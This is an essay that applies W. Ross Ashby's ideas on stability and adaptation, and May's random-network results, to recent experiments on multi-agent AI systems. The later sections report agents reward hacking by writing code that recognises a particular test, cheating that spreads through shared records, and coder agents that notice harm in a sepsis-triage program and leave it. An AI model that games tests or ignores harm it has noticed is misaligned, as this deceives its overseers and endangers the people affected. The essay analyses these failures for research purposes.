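Ashby's tables of random whole numbers had suggested that large systems assembled at random are seldom stable. In 1970 he and M. R. Gardner tested this by computer, using networks of four, seven and ten variables that were each stable alone. They varied the connectance, the share of possible links that are present. Their results suggested that large networks would stay stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly become unstable. Weintraub and Makridakis (1971), in *On the synthesis of general systems*, extended Ashby's work mathematically and found that the probability of stability falls exponentially as variables are added to a random linear system.

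These results contradicted a view common among ecologists. As *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* recounts, Robert MacArthur and Charles Elton had argued in the 1950s that communities with more species and more interactions would be more stable.

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May derived the critical point for large networks. Let n be the number of variables, C the connectance and σ the typical strength of a link (the root mean square). Each variable returns to equilibrium at a rate of 1 when alone, and the links are as likely to be positive as negative. The network is then almost certainly stable if

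σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. Each variable receives about nC links. Because their signs are random, their effects partly cancel and their combined strength grows only as the square root of their number. Stability requires this combined strength to be less than the variable's tendency to correct itself.

Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, give an example with C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The condition requires nC to be below 4, so it fails for 41 or more species. If C doubles, the limit falls to 20. The transition is less exact in networks this small, and networks of 50 species were still stable at least half the time in their simulations.

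The signs of the links matter as much as their number. Allesina and Tang kept the link strengths the same but arranged the links in pairs. The stability condition failed at 303 or more species when the two effects in each pair had opposite signs, as between predator and prey, but at 15 or more when they had the same sign. Ashby's three-unit run on the homeostat ended with opposite signs in both of its pairs, so it had reached by trial and error the arrangement that Allesina and Tang later found to be stable with more species.

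### Whether blocks help

May thought that a network was more likely to be stable if its links were arranged in blocks. Using Gardner and Ashby's computations, he compared two networks of 12 species. One had 15 per cent of its possible links, placed at random, and was almost never stable. The other consisted of three separate blocks of four species, each with 45 per cent of its possible links, and was stable 35 per cent of the time. He warned that the result had only qualitative significance.

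May's condition does not explain the advantage. It depends on nC, which is 1.8 for both the undivided network (12 × 0.15) and each block (4 × 0.45). If the condition held exactly, the two networks would be equally stable. The benefit must come from the networks' small size, which makes the transition from stability to instability more gradual, so it can't simply be extended to a large brain or ecosystem.

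Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, examined large networks directly. They simulated communities of 1,000 species with a connectance of 0.2, divided the species into two groups, and varied how many links fell within the groups while keeping the overall density the same. They then measured how much self-correction each network needed to be stable, and compared it with an undivided network. Concentrating links within the groups had these effects:

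| Average effect of one species on another | Groups of equal size | Groups of unequal size |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Moderately stabilising | Much less benefit, sometimes destabilising |
| Near zero | No effect | Destabilising |
| Positive | No effect | Destabilising |

Counting links explains the effect of unequal groups. In an undivided network of this kind, each species has about 200 partners. If the network splits completely into groups of 250 and 750 but keeps the same number of links, each species in the larger group has about 240 partners. By May's condition, that group needs about ten per cent more self-correction than the undivided network. When Grilli and colleagues added a simple food-web structure, in which larger species eat smaller ones, even the benefit for equal groups with negative interactions became negligible.

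Field studies look more favourable to blocks. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability*, a review of research on microbial communities, finds strong agreement that high modularity is associated with stability, although most of the studies concern soil. But some researchers use modularity itself as a measure of stability, so their agreement is not evidence that one causes the other.

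### Fixed links and changing links

All these calculations keep the links fixed. May draws their strengths at random once, and the resulting network is either stable or unstable. Ashby's parts change their settings at random after each failure, so a low probability of stability means a long search rather than permanent failure. The length of the search depends on whether the parts that have succeeded can keep their settings.

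If three of May's blocks are all stable 35 per cent of the time, each is stable about 70 per cent of the time. Thirty such blocks, with 120 variables in total, would all be stable in about one draw in 36,000. A machine that redrew every link after any failure would therefore need about 36,000 attempts on average. If each block redrew only its own links and stopped once it was stable, all thirty would usually be stable within about four rounds. Division into blocks therefore speeds up adaptation even where it does not make a fixed network more stable. Grilli and colleagues found no gain in stability for equal groups whose average interaction is near zero or positive.

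Unlike rearranging links, Ashby's walls of constancies stop a variable's links from counting while that variable is constant. In the example from Allesina and Tang, a network of 1,000 variables is far beyond the limit, but if only ten are active at a time, σ√(nC) is 0.5 and the condition is easily met. Every set of ten that becomes active must still meet the condition. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) list several ways theorists have escaped May's limit by changing his assumptions. One is to let the strength of interactions depend on population sizes, which similarly allows the effective links to change with the state of the system.

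The search for thirty blocks is quick because the blocks are not connected. When they are linked, one block's new settings can upset a neighbour that had finished its search, which is why Ashby's adapted share levelled off. A stable network is also not necessarily adapted. An animal can reliably return to an equilibrium in which it starves, and only feedback from its essential variables would make it leave.

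## 2025 and 2026: local adaptation and stability in AI agents

Several writers have used Ashby's ideas to design or explain AI agents, but the multistable system seems to be missing from their work. They rely mainly on the ultrastable system, whose faults led Ashby to develop the multistable system. Recent experiments on teams of AI agents are also relevant to the multistable system. The researchers did not frame their results in Ashby's terms, so the comparisons here are interpretations of their findings.

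### What writers on AI agents take from Ashby

In *Viable Systems* (2026), the programmer Tim Kellogg explains how Strix, an agent he built, corrects itself. Strix keeps its values and habits in short texts called memory blocks, which the software adds to every prompt. After Strix sends a message, a second agent checks it for unwanted behaviour, such as idle questions that only prolong a conversation. If the checker finds any, it sends Strix a note, and Strix may then rewrite its memory blocks.

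This resembles ultrastability, because a detected fault leads to a change in lasting settings. But Strix chooses the new settings by reasoning about the fault, not at random. After building Strix, Kellogg recognised its structure in the work of the management theorist Stafford Beer, whose viable system model divides any self-maintaining organisation into five functions. The article does not mention Ashby. *VSM*, a set of notes that Strix wrote and Kellogg posted online, mentions him only for the law of requisite variety, according to which a regulator needs at least as many possible responses as there are states in the system it is trying to control.

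Kellogg's evidence for the design is his own experience, which is mixed. In an earlier post, *Is Strix Alive?*, he reported that Strix "collapsed" when he left it with little to do over Christmas.

In Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, Strix has since produced modern retellings of chapters 8 and 9 of *Design for a Brain*, on the homeostat and on ultrastability in animals. Neither chapter includes Ashby's list of the machine's failings, one of which applies to Strix. Every prompt includes the memory blocks, so a change that stops the idle questions could also affect how Strix does research. The homeostat similarly lost its settings for one environment while it searched for settings for another. Strix has a safeguard that the homeostat lacked. Kellogg stores the memory blocks in Git, which records each saved version of a file, so he can restore an old setting.

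*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) bases its proposal directly on ultrastability. Its agents have an inner loop that steers them back to the task and an outer loop that revises their representation of the goal if the inner loop keeps failing. This departs from Ashby's design, in which an ultrastable automatic pilot changes its wiring until the wings are level but can't change what counts as level. An agent that can revise its goal might correct a misunderstanding, or it might end the failures by adopting an easier goal.

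*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (Li, 2026) uses ultrastability to decide when a memory system should change its structure. The system has to recognise noisy versions of stored patterns while new patterns arrive and old ones drift. A fast process matches each input to an existing memory. A slower process creates a new memory only when evidence that a pattern is new crosses a high threshold, so that ordinary noise does not fill the store. Later inputs cannot alter an established memory, which prevents forgetting, much as Ashby supposed that an animal's older skills become fixed. In tests on synthetic data, the system settled on the number of memories that a separate search had found to be best, but its recall was no more accurate than that of strong alternatives. The system uses only one memory for each input, so it never has to coordinate several memories.

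Other writers use related ideas. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) revisits Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 theorem that a good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. *Gubernaut* (2026) adds a rule-based controller to a language-model agent to keep its emotional tone steady. *faul_sname's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that homeostatic agents, which keep several quantities within limits, have considerable advantages as long as cooperation is worthwhile. None of these works addresses how multiple adapting parts can avoid disrupting one another.

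### Ashby's terms in a composite agent

Ashby's terms translate fairly easily into the components of a composite agent:

| Ashby's term | In a composite agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main variables | Whatever changes as the agents work | Draft code, messages |
| Essential variable | A measured quantity that must stay within limits | Number of failing tests |
| Step-functions | Lasting settings that change after a failure | Prompts, memory files, weights |
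| Terminal field | Behaviour under settings that no longer trigger a change | Every check passes |
| Wall of constancies | Something unchanging that separates two parts | A fixed interface between two modules |
| Dispersion | Different tasks activate different parts | Billing questions go to one agent, bug reports to another |

The three kinds of step-function differ in how many agents they affect. A prompt or memory file is local if only one agent reads it. Weights, the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training, are local only if each agent has its own. When ten agents run on one model, retraining the model to correct one agent changes all ten.

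A fixed interface keeps changes in one module from disrupting another only if the meaning of the data it carries also stays fixed. Suppose one module calculates prices and another prints invoices. The first can change how it works internally as long as it returns the same prices. If it starts to include tax, the invoices will be wrong, even though the interface still carries a single number in the same format.

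### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Ashby limited the multistable system to environments whose parts interact weakly. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of when a team of agents does better than one. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

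On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 63 per cent on average and single agents 35 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent. One agent could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a wall, for example, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the item, and each step depends on the one before. Teams had separate agents find the recipe and check the materials, which used up their budget on messages about things a third agent could easily find out itself.

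Teams whose members did not communicate come closest to Ashby's iterated systems. Of the teams compared, they gained the least on finance tasks (57 per cent) and lost the most on crafting tasks (70 per cent).

The single agent's score may also explain part of the contrast between the two tasks. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent scored above about 45 per cent, and single agents scored 57 per cent on crafting. But this score can't be the only cause. On command-line tasks, single agents scored 34 per cent, about the same as on finance, yet one kind of team lost 19 per cent and the best gained only 2 per cent. On office tasks, single agents scored 63 per cent, and no kind of team lost more than 11 per cent. The structure of the task probably matters as well, though six sets of tasks are too few to separate the two causes clearly. The models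 all date from 2025 or earlier, so current teams may gain or lose different amounts.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a limit on efficient team size in software development. The amount of text that each agent processed fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. This measures resource use rather than quality, but the rise fits Ashby's picture, since agents that did not have to coordinate would not need to process more text each as the team grew.

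### Two modules that pass and a program that fails

Dividing a task well among modules doesn't guarantee that the whole task will succeed. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to offer free delivery on orders that total £50 or more after discounts. The agent has a writing module, which must keep failing tests at zero, and a testing module, whose tests must run without errors and cover 90 per cent of the code. A module that misses its limit revises its own prompt and tries again.

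The writing module mistakenly compares the price with £50 before taking off the discount. To get an expected answer for a £60 order with 20 per cent off, the testing module runs the code and records the result, which is free delivery. This is wrong, because the customer pays £48 after the discount and should have paid for delivery. But every test passes and the coverage is high enough, so neither module changes anything and the system stays in equilibrium.

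Now suppose the shop adds its own test, which expects a delivery charge on that order, and sends the failure to the writing module. The module corrects its code, and the old test fails. No correct program can pass both tests, so the writing module keeps revising, while the testing module is still within its limits and does nothing. If the failure goes to the testing module instead, that module can correct its test, and the writing module then fails the corrected test and repairs the code. Ashby reached this problem of targeted feedback in 1956, in which the same signal leads to a repair or an endless search depending on which part receives it.

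Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a similar gap between parts and whole in an experiment. A manager agent split a programming job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder agent, with all nine agents running on the same model. In one job, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, with treatment priced at $4,000 and discharge at $500. It could not meet both targets, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 people, and those treatments alone would cost $1,080 per patient when averaged over all 100.

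With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A program that treats fewer people also costs less, so the sepsis teams had not failed on every count, but they had settled on a compromise that a single agent would usually have avoided.

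Reviewing each module did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. In Ashby's terms, this gave an essential variable of the whole feedback to every part.

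Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice harm and try to fix it. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. However, the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The comparison between teams with and without a safety lead does not depend on those labels, so it is stronger evidence.

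A safety lead also reduces the benefit of dividing the system into modules, because one agent has to understand all the modules and may alter any of them. That is practical with eight modules but would be much harder with a thousand.

### When a rejected solution stays in view

In the delivery example, the writing module could cheat by writing code that recognises the old test and returns the answer needed to pass. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) put agents in this position. Each programming problem included one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round.

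Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Other agents could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

A setting that the homeostat rejects has no further effect, but a rejected cheat in a shared record can still show other agents a method that passes the test, so rejection does not act as a wall of constancies. Starting a new conversation came closer to doing so. On a new problem in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were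 39 and 32 per cent.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Differences between problems may explain some of this gap, since no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on one problem. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of cause and effect.

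Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its decision whether to cheat was the same whatever the record contained, so by Ashby's definition it was independent of the record. A part can therefore resist a neighbour's fault even when nothing blocks the path between them.

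### Agents that meet in a shared environment

In Ashby's 1960 design, the organism's parts affect one another only through the environment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a similar arrangement. In 77 scenarios, it compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in "silent" ones.

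In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, a team that could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent, and a team that could not achieved 7 per cent. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Each agent had information about its own user's needs, but no agent was assigned to rank everyone's jobs. With the addition of a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

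Silent teams did much better at a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. With Opus 5, they succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for teams that could send messages. The agents all had access to shared patient notes, so they could pass on information through the environment. In Ashby's design too, a part can adjust to the others only if their effects on the environment reach it.

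Messages did not always reach agents in time. In a third environment, agents arranged group meals and bookings in which one user had made a particular request. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun unchanged.

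In all these trials the researchers, not the agents, made the lasting changes by adding a lead agent, rewriting instructions or blocking checkout. The results therefore can't show whether local trial and error would have worked, but they do show that better settings existed. At the clinic, new instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent.

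### Where the comparison breaks down

Ashby's arithmetic depends on each part having an independent chance of success, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one fault in ten, together they will miss only one in a hundred if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if they are copies that miss the same faults.

Similarity between agents can also cause failures. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents shared resources that allowed them to complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, they completed 6.00 on average. When each agent's prompt contained a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine prompts contained the same number, it fell to 5.12. Across all groups, agents asked for the main resource about equally often whether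 their numbers were different or the same. The different numbers helped agents within each group make different choices. The homeostat's random switch settings gave it this variety from the start.

Language-model agents also exchange far more information than the parts Ashby had in mind. A homeostat unit receives a few currents, whereas one message between agents can contain a complete method, as the copied cheats did. A team whose members share only one file looks loosely joined on a diagram, but it may therefore be close to the richly joined case that Ashby set aside.

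The agents do not search at random either. A language model can read an error message and work out which file to change, so Ashby's estimates of search time are a poor guide to how long such a team would need. However, agents do not always fix the faults they find. Some coders in the sepsis experiment noticed harm and left it alone. An informed search can also pass a badly chosen check in ways that a random search would almost never find, such as by writing code that recognises one particular test.
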